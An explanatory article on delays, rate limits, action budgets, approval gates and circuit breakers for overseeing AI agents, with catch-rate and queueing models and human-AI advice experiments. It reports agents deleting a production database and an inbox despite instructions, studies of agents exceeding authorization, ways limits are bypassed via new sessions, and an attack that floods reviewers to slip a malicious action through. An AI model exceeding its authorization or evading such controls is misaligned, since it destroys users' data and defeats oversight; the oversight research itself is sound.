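# Delays, Rate Limits and Action Budgets for AI Agents: Effects on Error Catching and Their Cost

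## What delays, rate limits and action budgets are

Delays, rate limits and action budgets restrict how fast an AI agent may act, or how much it may do before a person has to step in. An AI agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that runs in a loop with tools, taking actions and seeing their results. It may search a mailbox, change a row in a database, send a message or pay an invoice, all much faster than the people responsible for it can follow. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, retells a company founder's account from April 2026 of an agent that deleted the firm's production database and its backups in nine seconds, with one call to a cloud provider. Restricting agents' speed or number of actions is one proposed remedy. Most versions apply to a single agent working on a single task, though some proposals would delay whole populations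 of agents at once.

### Where each limit sits in the agent's loop

An agent runs in a loop, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes for the company's coding agent. A program around the model, often called the harness, combines the user's request with any standing instructions and sends the text to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the text and queries the model again, repeating this until the model stops requesting tools. The model therefore never accesses a database directly. Ordinary software can delay, count or refuse its requests before they are executed, and nearly all the limits are applied at that point.

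Suppose a firm asks an agent to delete closed accounts from a customer database of 40,000 records. The agent assumes an account is closed if its "last order" field is blank. That is usually right, but the field is also blank for 3,000 live customers whose records came from an older system. At ten deletions a second, deleting those 3,000 records takes five minutes.

An *enforced delay* is a fixed wait, set outside the model, between the agent's decision and its execution. If nobody is watching, a one-minute delay only means that the same 3,000 customer records are deleted a minute later. The delay becomes useful when it is also a *cancellation window*, during which a person or a monitor (a program, often another model, that watches the agent) can cancel the pending action. The firm's data manager then has a minute to check the list of pending deletions and notice a customer she spoke to that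 morning.

An *approval gate* holds the action until someone approves it. If the manager is at lunch, the deletion waits, whereas with a cancellation window it goes ahead once the window expires. A *forced pause* delays the reviewer instead of the agent. For example, the "approve" button might stay disabled for ten seconds, in the hope that she will read the list before clicking.

A *rate limit* caps actions per unit of time. At 20 deletions a minute, the 3,000 wrong ones take two and a half hours, so a manager who comes back after 45 minutes finds at most 900 customers deleted. If she comes back the next morning, all 3,000 will be gone. An *action budget* caps the number of actions with outside effects that the agent may take in one task. With a budget of 200 deletions, the agent stops at 200 whether or not anyone is watching, and its reading and searching do not count towards the budget.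 A *compute budget* caps tokens (the fragments of words in which providers measure a model's text), steps, money or running time, regardless of what the actions do. Five dollars' worth of tokens might run out after three deletions or after all 3,000, depending on how much text the model produces along the way. A *circuit breaker* halts activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. For example, the firm could have one that trips when more than one per cent of the table is deleted within ten minutes.

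The order of these checks matters because a counter updated after execution would record an overrun without preventing it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, gives a sequence in pseudocode. For each requested call, the harness checks that the agent may use the tool, updates the budget counters, and stops if any counter has passed its limit. A call that would change something must also pass a gate before the harness executes it. The sequence is a template that Bilal and colleagues did not test as a running system. They note that a model that keeps producing empty plans advances no counter, so the loop may never end. A compute budget would guard against this, so it is useful even when the main concern is something else.

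They also write the budget as four separate bounds, on tool calls, tokens, time and risk. The bound on tool calls has the form

c(τ₁) + c(τ₂) + … + c(τₙ) ≤ B,

where τᵢ is the i-th tool call, c is the cost assigned to it and B is the allowance. If c is 1 for every call, the formula caps activity of any kind. Set c to 0 for calls that only read and to 1 for calls that change something outside, and it becomes an action budget.

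### What the limits are for

Advocates of such limits want them to do one or more of three things: give someone time to notice an error, make a reviewer think more, and cap the harm if nobody notices.

The usual argument for rate limits is that they allow time to notice bad actions. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, says that rate limiting will not prevent a damaging action, but it reduces the number of bad actions possible in a given period, which gives monitoring a better chance of discovering them before the damage is large. This depends on there being some monitoring, so a one-minute cancellation window at three in the morning is useless if nobody is awake and no program is checking.

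A forced pause is meant to make a reviewer think, and so reduce *overreliance*, which means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. A manager who has approved forty correct deletions may well approve the next one without reading it. Whether a pause interrupts that habit depends on the reviewer, who could just as easily spend the time looking at a phone.

An action budget can limit harm even when nobody is watching the agent. Bilal and colleagues call budgets "not only a cost-control device", because a budget also sets a point at which an agent must stop, escalate or roll back. But an action budget counts all actions equally, however harmful they are. The founder's database was deleted with one call, which a budget of one action would have allowed. Even a small budget is too large for an *irreversible action*, one whose effects cannot be undone, so the useful control is an approval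 gate or a flat prohibition.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a limit

If the firm had only told its agent to delete no more than 200 records without asking, the model might not have followed the instruction, which would have been just part of the text it receives. The instruction might also have been lost in compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary once the conversation grows too long for the model to take in. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, warns that compaction can remove a boundary the user has stated in conversation, and recommends a deny rule, which the harness enforces, as the hard guarantee. Something similar seems to have happened in February 2026 to a Meta researcher whose agent kept deleting her email after she had told it to wait for approval, a case described in SmarterArticles'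 *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026).

Two large tests suggest that the problem goes beyond lost text. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested 24 combinations of model and harness in 6,864 sandboxed trials. Agents acted outside their authorization in 17.6 per cent of runs with planted malicious text and in 23.5 per cent of runs with only ordinary, benign pressures. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), which covered 13 models and 25,207 runs, also found that agents exceeded their permissions with no attacker present, because the extra access looked useful. Both tests concern permissions in general, so they do not show how often an agent would break a simple numerical cap, which may be easier to obey.

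Lambert says the underlying problem with putting a rule in the prompt is that the control is then in the same place as the actor it is meant to control. OWASP therefore advises developers to put authorization in the downstream systems and not to let a model decide whether its own action is allowed. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has sold such a checkpoint since March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), it sits outside the agent's code, intercepts each tool request and checks it against written policies before the tool can run.

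An outside limit can still be bypassed. AWS's *Temporal policies*, which documents rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions, notes that the counts apply within one session and that the caller supplies the session's identifier. A new session therefore starts a new count. Overrides can also bypass a limit. A practitioner's talk at the 2026 AI Engineer conference describes preventing this with an override command that does not work inside an agent's session, so the agent can only ask a human to run it.

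### What current tools offer

Most ready-made caps in agent tools limit spending. Docker, whose software packages and runs other programs, is typical. Docker's *Budget* describes limits on money, tokens and agents' working time. Agents that share a named budget draw on the same allowance, so a run can't multiply it by splitting into sub-agents. When a run reaches its budget, it stops, and the user can get past the limit only by editing the configuration file. Docker's separate cap on iterations, or rounds of the loop, lets the user choose to continue. This difference matters for oversight because the value of a cap that one click removes depends on how carefully the user decides whether to click. A budget applies only if the user declares one, and Docker checks it only between turns, so a run can exceed it by whatever the current turn uses.

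Claude Code has comparable caps on dollars and turns, but only for non-interactive runs. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lists cost control first among the uses of its cap on model calls. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, which shows demand for such caps. The remedies it compares cap money or tokens.

A compute budget is a poor substitute for an action budget. *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped* (tianpan.co, 2026) explains that models use up tokens on reasoning, while the actions that follow, such as sending an e-mail or confirming a booking, use almost no compute. If the harness checks the budget only between model calls, three quick tool calls that follow a token-heavy response will all run before the cap can stop them. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, makes the same distinction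 more formally. It states that a budget limits how much permitted work may run but does not authorize that work, and that accounting for an external effect afterward cannot undo it.

Some systems cap an agent's outside effects. GitHub's system for running agents on code repositories gives the agent read-only access and sends everything it writes through a separate, limited channel. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* lists a default maximum of one for assigning work to another agent and one for starting another workflow, because agents that each start several more would multiply quickly. Users also cannot turn off a fixed wait of ten seconds between agent assignments and five seconds between workflow starts. GitHub's stated reasons for the waits are to prevent bursts and spread the load, with no mention of giving people time to review the actions. In effect, the waits are a rate limit and provide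 no cancellation window, because they fall between actions. The first assignment goes out immediately, and five take about 40 seconds.

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives example rules for an agent that can transfer money. One rule denies the fourth transfer within five minutes. Another accounts for the size of transfers, which a plain count ignores, by denying any transfer that would bring the five-minute total to 3,000. After two transfers of 1,000, for example, it denies another of the same amount. A third rule imposes a one-minute cool-down after each completed transfer. These are patterns for customers to adapt, and they protect only customers who write the rules. LangChain's cap on calls to a named tool also depends on the developer setting it up. It would serve as an action budget if the developer named a tool that deletes or sends things, but LangChain's own example limits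 a search tool.

Circuit breakers come in several forms. Tenxyte, a small open-source library, suspends an agent's access token by default once the agent passes 60 requests in a minute, 1,000 requests in total or ten consecutive errors. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. If that model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic, in an unattended run the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working.

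AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* gives the fullest advice on approval gates. It warns that sending every action to a human leads to rubber-stamp approvals, and recommends matching the level of review to the risk. Reads need no approval, low-risk writes need one reviewer, and deletions, payments and messages to outsiders need stricter review, perhaps by several people. If nobody responds in time, the usual fallback is to block the action. AWS also recommends using fixed rules to classify risk, because hostile text in a request could cause a language model to rate it as harmless. Under this scheme, the database agent could read all 40,000 records without approval but would have to stop for review before its first deletion.

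Actual products apply these controls less consistently. AWS's agent for managing cloud costs asks for approval before filing a ticket when a person started the work from a chat or an on-demand task, but not during scheduled runs, which nobody is likely to be watching. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and found a way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four agents that act autonomously had no documented stop option, and nine had no documented guardrails of any kind. Some of these agents may have undocumented controls.

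### How to tell whether a limit works

The *catch rate* is the share of errors stopped before they take effect. If the data manager cancels 2,400 of the 3,000 wrong deletions, the catch rate is 80 per cent. It depends partly on *detection time*, the time from the start of an error until someone or something recognises it. The harm done before the stop is a separate measure, here the 600 customers already deleted. An action budget can reduce this harm even if nobody catches an error. A budget of 200 ends the run after 200 wrong deletions, so the firm loses a fifteenth of what it would otherwise have lost.

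These gains come with two kinds of loss. A *false halt* is a stop or pause applied to an agent that was doing nothing wrong. If all 600 accounts really had been closed, a budget of 200 deletions would have stopped the agent twice before it finished, assuming that each approval allowed another 200. *Capability cost* is the loss of task success, speed or money that a limit causes. At 20 deletions a minute, for example, deleting the 600 accounts takes half an hour instead of one minute. A trial that reports only the catch rate can make almost any limit look good, even a budget of zero, which prevents wrong deletions by preventing all deletions.

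## Theory: what extra time and hard caps can buy

A cancellation window stops an error only if someone is looking at the pending action and recognises the problem before the window closes. If w is the probability that someone is looking, and T is the time that person needs to recognise the error, then a window of length d has

catch rate = w × P(T < d).

The simplest assumption about T is that a person who has not yet spotted the error is equally likely to spot it in each further second. T then has an exponential distribution. If its average is m, the catch rate is w(1 − e^(−d/m)).

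Suppose, as an invented example, that someone watches half of an agent's actions and needs 20 seconds on average to recognise a bad one. They would catch about 11 per cent of errors with a 5-second window, 39 per cent with 30 seconds and 48 per cent with 60 seconds. They could never catch more than 50 per cent, however long the window, because nobody is watching the other half of the actions. Doubling the window from 30 to 60 seconds raises the share of errors caught by nine percentage points, whereas keeping it at 30 seconds and watching 90 per cent of the actions raises it by 31.

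These figures flatter short windows. If the reviewer needs five seconds just to open the request, a five-second window catches nothing. There are also errors that nobody would recognise from what is on the screen, such as a live customer whose record looks exactly like a closed account. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a mathematical model of people checking AI output, allow for this. They assume that the probability of missing an error after a review of length r is

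p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr),

where p₀ is the probability of missing it with no review, κ is the reviewer's skill and p∞ is the part that no amount of review removes. With p₀ at 1, κ at one twentieth per second and p∞ at zero, this is the same curve as above. If p∞ is 20 per cent, the 30-second window catches 31 per cent of errors instead of 39, and the ceiling falls to 40.

A much longer window can raise w. A manager who looks at the list of pending actions once an hour will see one action in 60 if the window is one minute, and half of them if it is 30 minutes. A monitoring program that checks every action within a second or two needs a window of only a few seconds, and its catch rate then depends almost entirely on which errors it can recognise.

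### How many harmful actions get through

If nobody catches the first wrong action, the harm depends on how many more follow. An agent that takes r harmful actions per unit of time, and stops as soon as someone detects the problem at time T, takes rT of them. An action budget of B ends the run sooner if the agent reaches B first, so

harmful actions = min(rT, B).

Suppose that the agent deleting ten customer records a second is wrong every time. If the manager notices after two minutes, she has lost 1,200 records. A rate limit of 20 deletions a minute would have reduced the loss to 40, and a budget of 200 deletions would have reduced it to 200. If she notices after an hour, the rate limit alone allows 1,200 deletions, but the budget still allows only 200. The two limits allow the same loss if she notices after B/r, which is ten minutes here. The rate limit protects her better if she notices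 sooner than that, and the budget does if she notices later.

Budgets prevent more harm than one would calculate from the average detection time alone. If the detection time T is exponential with average m, an agent that takes harmful actions at rate r under a budget of B takes rm(1 − e^(−B/rm)) of them on average. At 20 deletions a minute and an average detection time of ten minutes, the agent deletes 200 records on average without a budget. A budget of 200 lowers that average to 126, because it stops the agent at 200 deletions even when nobody notices for an hour.

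A cancellation window can also reduce the loss from a burst of deletions that is already under way. If the agent queues its deletions without waiting for each result, and each one is held for a time d before it runs, a manager who recognises the problem can cancel everything still pending. The loss falls from rT to r(T − d). At ten deletions a second, a one-minute window saves up to 600 records.

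A budget or rate limit that counts calls does not help against a single catastrophic call, like the one that deleted the founder's database. If one command drops the whole table of 40,000 records, the formula correctly gives one harmful action, but the firm has lost all its records. The firm could instead charge each call to the budget by the number of records it would delete. A budget of 200 records would then block the command, provided that the harness can work out the number before running it. Without such a count, a 30-second cancellation window with the 39 per cent catch rate from the earlier example leaves an expected loss of about 24,500 records.

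### What the waiting costs

An enforced delay slows every action it covers, including the correct ones. Agents usually wait for the result of one call before making the next, so the delays add up. An agent that makes 500 tool calls in sequence, with a 30-second delay before each, waits four hours and ten minutes in total.

Very few of those calls may need the wait. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface, and only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, four of the 500 calls would wait, for two minutes in total. That figure is rough, because Anthropic's own model classified the calls and nobody could inspect the underlying data by hand. Nearly half the calls also came from software engineering, and an agent that sends invoices all day would have a far higher share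 of irreversible calls. A selective delay also depends on correct labels. If one irreversible action in ten is mislabelled, those actions run without a delay, and the catch rate for irreversible errors falls from 39 to 35 per cent.

The catch-rate formula also gives a rule for choosing the length of the wait. Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, L the loss that catching it avoids, and v the cost of a second's delay. One more second is worth having as long as pL(w/m)e^(−d/m) exceeds v, so the best window is

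d = m × ln(pLw / mv),

or zero if the fraction in brackets is below 1. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong one costs $10,000 and delay costs one cent a second. With the earlier values of w and m, the best window is 64 seconds. If a wrong action costs only $20, the best window is zero.

The best window is shorter when people watch fewer of the actions. If someone watches only a quarter of them, the best window in the $10,000 case drops to about 50 seconds, because each second of waiting catches fewer errors. A firm that rarely watches its agents would do better with budgets and approval gates than with long delays. The rule doesn't account for actions that go stale while they wait, and including them would shorten the best window further.

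### When the reviewer falls behind

The calculations so far give every action the reviewer's immediate attention. In practice several agents may send requests to the same person, and requests then wait in a queue. Suppose that requests arrive at random and that a review takes s on average, with exponentially distributed times. If ρ is the fraction of the reviewer's time that the requests take up, a request waits on average

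s × ρ/(1 − ρ)

before the reviewer opens it. The time from the request to the end of the review averages s/(1 − ρ) and is also exponential, so the share of reviews that finish within a window d is 1 − e^(−d(1 − ρ)/s).

The table applies this to a hypothetical reviewer who is always on duty and takes 20 seconds per review, so they can handle at most 180 requests an hour. The cancellation window is one minute.

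| Requests per hour | Share of reviewer's time used | Average wait before review | Reviewed within the window | Reviewed in time, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50% | 20 s | 78% | 70 |
| 120 | 67% | 40 s | 63% | 76 |
| 144 | 80% | 80 s | 45% | 65 |
| 162 | 90% | 180 s | 26% | 42 |
| 171 | 95% | 380 s | 14% | 24 |

Beyond about 120 requests an hour, additional requests reduce the number of actions reviewed in time, because the reviewer takes requests in order and spends much of the hour on ones whose review windows have already closed. Software that removed expired requests from the list would make this drop smaller.

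Real waits may be longer than those in the table. In the more general formula that Bartolucci and Vivo use, the average wait also includes the factor (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of the review time divided by its mean. The table uses c = 1. A mixture of one-click approvals and long investigations could easily have c = 2, which makes the average wait two and a half times as long for the same average review time.

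Bartolucci and Vivo also derive how a rational reviewer responds to congestion. Because every minute spent on one item delays all the others, the reviewer approves more low-risk and medium-risk items unchecked and spends less time on the rest. This shortens the queue only until the missed errors come back as repair work. Suppose one approval in 20 later takes the same reviewer ten minutes to repair. The average request then takes 50 seconds instead of 20, and the reviewer's capacity falls from 180 requests an hour to 72.

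One remedy is to limit the agents to what reviewers can handle. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommends setting a maximum review load per person, above which the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Slowing down helps only if the agents then submit fewer requests. In the table, a rate limit that cuts requests from 162 an hour to 90 raises the number reviewed in time from 42 to 70, whereas holding each request slightly longer has no effect.

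Any review window also needs a rule for actions that nobody has reviewed by the time it closes. At 162 requests an hour, about 120 go unreviewed. Suppose that one request in 50 is harmful. If expired actions run, two or three harmful ones take effect every hour. If the harness drops them, none do, but nearly 120 harmless actions an hour are falsely halted, and agents that resubmit them make the queue longer. An attacker could flood the queue to get an action through if expired actions run, but could only block work if they are dropped. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling agents at run time, uses denial as the fail-safe and ties the time allowed for a human response to the period in which the action is still reversible. A firm could reasonably let easily reversed actions run when the window closes and drop the others.

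### Tired reviewers and clusters of errors

A reviewer who keeps up with the queue may still get worse at the job as requests accumulate. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 hand-labelled actions of coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge. A guard program gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold to the reviewer. Turan assumes that the reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

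r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With C at 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, catches 60 per cent of dangerous actions by the 45th and only 20 per cent from the 65th onward.

The quality of oversight follows an inverted U as the number of requests to the reviewer rises. A guard that escalates too few actions lets dangerous ones run without review, while one that escalates too many tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous actions. At a capacity of 25, the best policy escalated 64 per cent of actions and let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57 per cent when everything was escalated. At a capacity of 50, the best policy escalated 72 per cent of actions and let 22 per cent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39 per cent when everything was escalated.

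The simulation used no human reviewers, and the downward half of the curve follows directly from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, because ℓ counts all reviews so far, regardless of the time between them. The simulation therefore supports sending fewer requests, but it cannot show whether spreading the same requests over a longer time would help. Evidence from people has to come from elsewhere, such as a later user study of how often agents should ask for confirmation.

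Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time against a guard that escalated 88 per cent of routine actions. A guard that escalated 26 per cent held the success rate at zero until the attacker sent about 100. With 250 harmless actions, the attack succeeded about 80 per cent of the time against either guard. An action budget would limit how many harmless actions an attacker could send through one task.

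The harm formula is weak in treating r as constant, because one error can cause others. An agent that misreads a file may base its next five steps on the mistake. If each error leads on average to n further errors, with n below 1, the expected total, counting the original, is 1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n). That is two errors if n is 0.5 and five if n is 0.8.

In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) built a model of delegation in which each error temporarily raises the rate of further errors, and checking by a person weakens this effect. A supervisor decides how thoroughly to check, and when to move control between a cheap AI and an expensive human who works with AI help. They first tested whether errors cluster in real records. In 78 sessions of coding agents, which contained 52 errors, a model that used the history of errors predicted later ones better than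 a model without it. The same was true of 9,017 decisions from a benchmark. Both analyses were exploratory, and the error labels for the coding sessions were provisional. Errors can also cluster because some stretches of work are harder, although the comparison models took account of context.

They then trained a supervising policy by reinforcement learning in a simulated project. In runs that began under AI control, the human was in charge 0.9 per cent of the time when errors caused few further errors, 46 per cent at the baseline strength of this effect and 74 per cent at one and a half times the baseline. When the fixed cost of human control rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline, the human's share of the time fell from 76 to 14 per cent. When each handover cost more, whichever side started kept control for longer. Switching between human and AI scored better overall than leaving either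 in charge permanently.

This favours a circuit breaker that trips after a cluster of errors, rather than pauses at fixed intervals, because an agent that has just made several mistakes is the most likely to make another. The model does not estimate the value of a cancellation window, because Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor sees errors promptly. They expect that slower detection would let errors accumulate before a takeover and might make sustained supervision more valuable. Takeovers in the model also happen after a random wait, so it does not describe an emergency stop.

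### When a rate limit costs almost nothing

A rate limit disrupts normal activity very little when faulty activity is much faster. The classic example is limiting computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine over a network. Williamson observed in *Throttling Viruses* (2002) that an infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy one makes new contacts slowly and mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently. A limit on new contacts should therefore slow the worm and hardly affect the user. Williamson wanted the response to be automatic because worms spread far faster than people can react.

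Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built such a limit at Hewlett-Packard. Their program lets a machine connect freely to the five machines it contacted most recently. Other connections go into a queue, which releases one a second. If the queue reaches 100, the program blocks all further connections. The rate limit also detects worms, because normal use does not fill the queue. A worm that attempts v new connections a second should fill it in about 100/(v − 1) seconds, and a worm that attempts only one a second would never fill it. For 20 attempts a second the formula gives 5.3 seconds, and the measured time was 5.4. The program stopped Nimda, a real worm that made well over 100 attempts a second, in a quarter of a second, after one connection had got out.

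In preliminary tests, the program barely affected normal users. Researchers who ran it on their own machines reported no problems, and in recorded traffic from the company's network it did not mistake any legitimate activity for a worm. The design also limits the harm from mistakes. Below the threshold of 100, the program delays excess connections rather than dropping them, so a user who briefly exceeds the limit loses about a second.

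On a test network of 16 machines, the throttle slowed the Nimda worm only when most machines had it. With no throttles, Nimda infected all 16 in just over 20 minutes. Putting the throttle on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow the worm. With three quarters covered, the worm reached only about half the machines in the same time, and with all of them covered it did not spread. For a firm with many agents, a limit that some of them can avoid may achieve much less than the share of agents it covers would suggest.

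What a limit counts also affects how often it restricts legitimate work. *Empirical Analysis of Rate Limiting Mechanisms* (Wong, Bielski and colleagues, 2005) compared several schemes on real traffic and attack records from a large network. Schemes based on DNS, the system that translates names such as website names into numerical addresses, made far fewer errors than schemes based on other traffic statistics. Normal programs usually look up a name before they connect, while many worms try numerical addresses directly.

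Some agent failures resemble worms in that the fault makes the agent act much faster than usual. If a customer-service agent normally sends ten messages an hour and a fault makes it send 600, a limit of 20 an hour cuts the unwanted messages by a factor of 30 without slowing normal work. The database agent is a harder case because it deletes ten records a second whether or not it has chosen the right ones, so a limit of 20 deletions a minute slows correct and mistaken clean-ups equally.

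## Experiments on slowing down AI advice

The value of a cancellation window or a forced pause depends on what people do with the extra time. Most experiments on this question involve AI advice rather than AI actions. A participant answers a question with help from a computer whose suggestions are sometimes wrong. The experimenters add a wait, either before the suggestion appears or between the suggestion and the participant's final answer.

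A delay can reduce overreliance without improving anyone's judgment. If it only makes people warier of the AI, they will also reject more correct advice, a mistake called underreliance. Suppose an AI is right three times out of four, and a delay makes people reject ten more of every 100 suggestions, whether or not they are correct. On average, people then reject 2.5 more wrong suggestions and 7.5 more correct ones. Experiments therefore need to measure how often people reject correct advice as well as how often they reject wrong advice.

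### Waiting for the advice to appear

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, found that a slower response can help people judge how accurate an algorithm is. Park's master's thesis on this research, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), describes online and in-person studies in which separate groups did simple visual recognition tasks with a faster or slower algorithm. People followed a good algorithm more when it was slow, and a bad one somewhat less. A general change in trust would have moved both in the same direction, so participants seem to have used the wait to judge the algorithm. In interviews, they often said they had spent it thinking about the task and comparing the algorithm's way of estimating with their own.

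This is only partly encouraging for people who supervise agents. Park's participants had to tell a good algorithm from a bad one, whereas a supervisor usually has to catch a good agent's occasional mistakes. If waiting makes people follow good systems more, it may also make them accept more of those mistakes.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a 30-second wait as one of three *cognitive forcing* designs, which interrupt quick acceptance to make people think. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it misidentified the key ingredient in a quarter of the questions. In the waiting design, participants saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before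 the suggestion appeared. One of the other forcing designs required participants to answer before seeing the suggestion, and the other showed it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, other participants saw the suggestion immediately.

Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing designs for their main results. When the AI was wrong, participants followed its choice of ingredient 48 per cent of the time with forcing and 64 per cent without. They chose the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time with forcing and 8 per cent without. People who had no AI were right 49 per cent of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

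The 16-point fall in overreliance is evidence for the three forcing designs as a group, but it is unclear how much the 30-second wait itself contributed. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, but only about 44 people used each one, and each person saw just three wrong suggestions. The wait could have been noticeably better or worse than the other two designs without producing a significant difference.

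Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy. Participants found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent without. Since forcing made them much more accurate when the AI was wrong, it must have made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the averages gives a fall from 72 to 67 per cent in those cases. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the losses nearly cancelled the gains.

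People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, with their overreliance falling from 77 to 57 per cent. The fall from 50 to 37 per cent among the other participants was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people handled wrong suggestions best in the designs they liked and trusted least, so reviewers who can turn such a delay off may well do so.

### Pausing after the advice

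A pause after the advice is closer to a cancellation window, because the person can examine the suggestion while waiting. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested such a pause with about 30 people in each condition. Participants answered 30 two-option science questions, first alone and then with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right 71 per cent of the time. After each question, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

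Srinivasan and Thomason added the pause only when trust was above 8, because people relied too heavily on the AI most often when their trust was highest. In a separate task, doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower.

With high-trust participants, a ten-second pause between the suggestion and the final answer reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. When trust was below 5, the experimenters instead showed the message "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the suggestion. They hoped that sceptical users would take correct advice more seriously if the AI appeared to put effort into it. The message did not reduce underreliance or improve accuracy.

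The forced-pause result is the most direct evidence in these experiments for making a reviewer wait, but the pause came with a request to consider the advice carefully, which may account for some of the benefit. The trigger would also be hard to reproduce at work, where few people rate their trust after every decision. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each person's interactions, their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with the ratings.

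A pause before every decision might work less well than an occasional one. Srinivasan and Thomason also tested written explanations supporting the AI's suggestion, and locked the final answer for 15 seconds so that people would read them. Explanations shown only when trust was low reduced underreliance. When they appeared on every question, most of the benefit disappeared, and doctors who saw them were less accurate than doctors who saw none. The explanations may have caused this, since many of them supported wrong answers, but the constant 15-second lock clearly did not offset the loss in accuracy.

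### When slowness looks like care, or like a fault

A delay before an answer also affects what people think of the machine. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, isolated this effect by telling participants how long a prediction had taken instead of making them wait. In seven studies with 1,928 people in total, participants judged slow predictions from algorithms to be less accurate than fast ones, but slow predictions from people to be more accurate.

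In the last study, 200 people saw an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches and chose three, earning five pence for each correct one. Participants read that the algorithm had taken one to three seconds to make some predictions and 11 to 13 seconds to make others. Efendić and colleagues had assigned these times at random, so the times were unrelated to accuracy, yet 63.5 per cent of the predictions participants chose were fast ones.

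Efendić and colleagues suggest that people expect prediction to be easy for an algorithm, so a slow answer still signals effort, but the effort does not impress them. When the experimenters described a prediction as very difficult, participants rated slower answers as more accurate, whether they came from a person or an algorithm. In another study, each participant saw only fast or only slow predictions, and distrust of the slow ones grew with familiarity. The gap in perceived quality widened from 0.44 points on a seven-point scale at the first prediction to 0.78 at the twelfth.

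With a modern chatbot, by contrast, people rated delayed answers more highly. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people write or give advice with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first words of each answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. On a seven-point scale for thoughtfulness, participants rated the answers 5.76 after two seconds, 6.09 after nine and 6.11 after 20, although the same model wrote all of them. Participants also rated the two-second answers less useful than the nine-second ones.

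The delays had no detectable effect on how many prompts participants sent, how much text they copied, or how they rated their trust. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and only five said they had used the time productively, for example to reread the instructions. Park's interviewees reported much more reflection, perhaps because they had their own estimates to work on, while Tan and colleagues' participants were waiting for a draft. Tan and colleagues did not measure whether people accepted wrong answers, so the higher ratings do not show that slow answers increase overreliance.

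A delay of around ten seconds therefore made an algorithm look worse in one experiment and better in another. Perceived difficulty could explain this, since drafting a reply to a friend about a career change probably looks harder for a machine than forecasting a football result. But the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, people had six more years of experience with AI by the time of the later one, and only Tan and colleagues' participants actually waited.

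Evidence from everyday use suggests that how an answer appears matters more than how long it takes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (*Worth the Wait?*, 2026) analysed votes on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. To save money, the site sometimes showed a stored answer almost at once instead of having the model write a new one on screen. The 265 texts shown both ways won 57 per cent of their decisive votes when visitors watched them being written and 29 per cent when they appeared at once. Voters were also seven percentage points more likely to call the same text incorrect when it appeared at once.

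Slower answers gained no detectable advantage when visitors watched them being written. Across 324,029 conversations, Chen and colleagues ruled out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points in the chance of winning for each doubling of the wait. But each doubling of the first wait reduced the share of visitors who asked a second question by 1.3 points, from an average of 22 per cent. Asking another question is one way to check an answer, so a slower system could receive less scrutiny.

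### Separating thought from appearances

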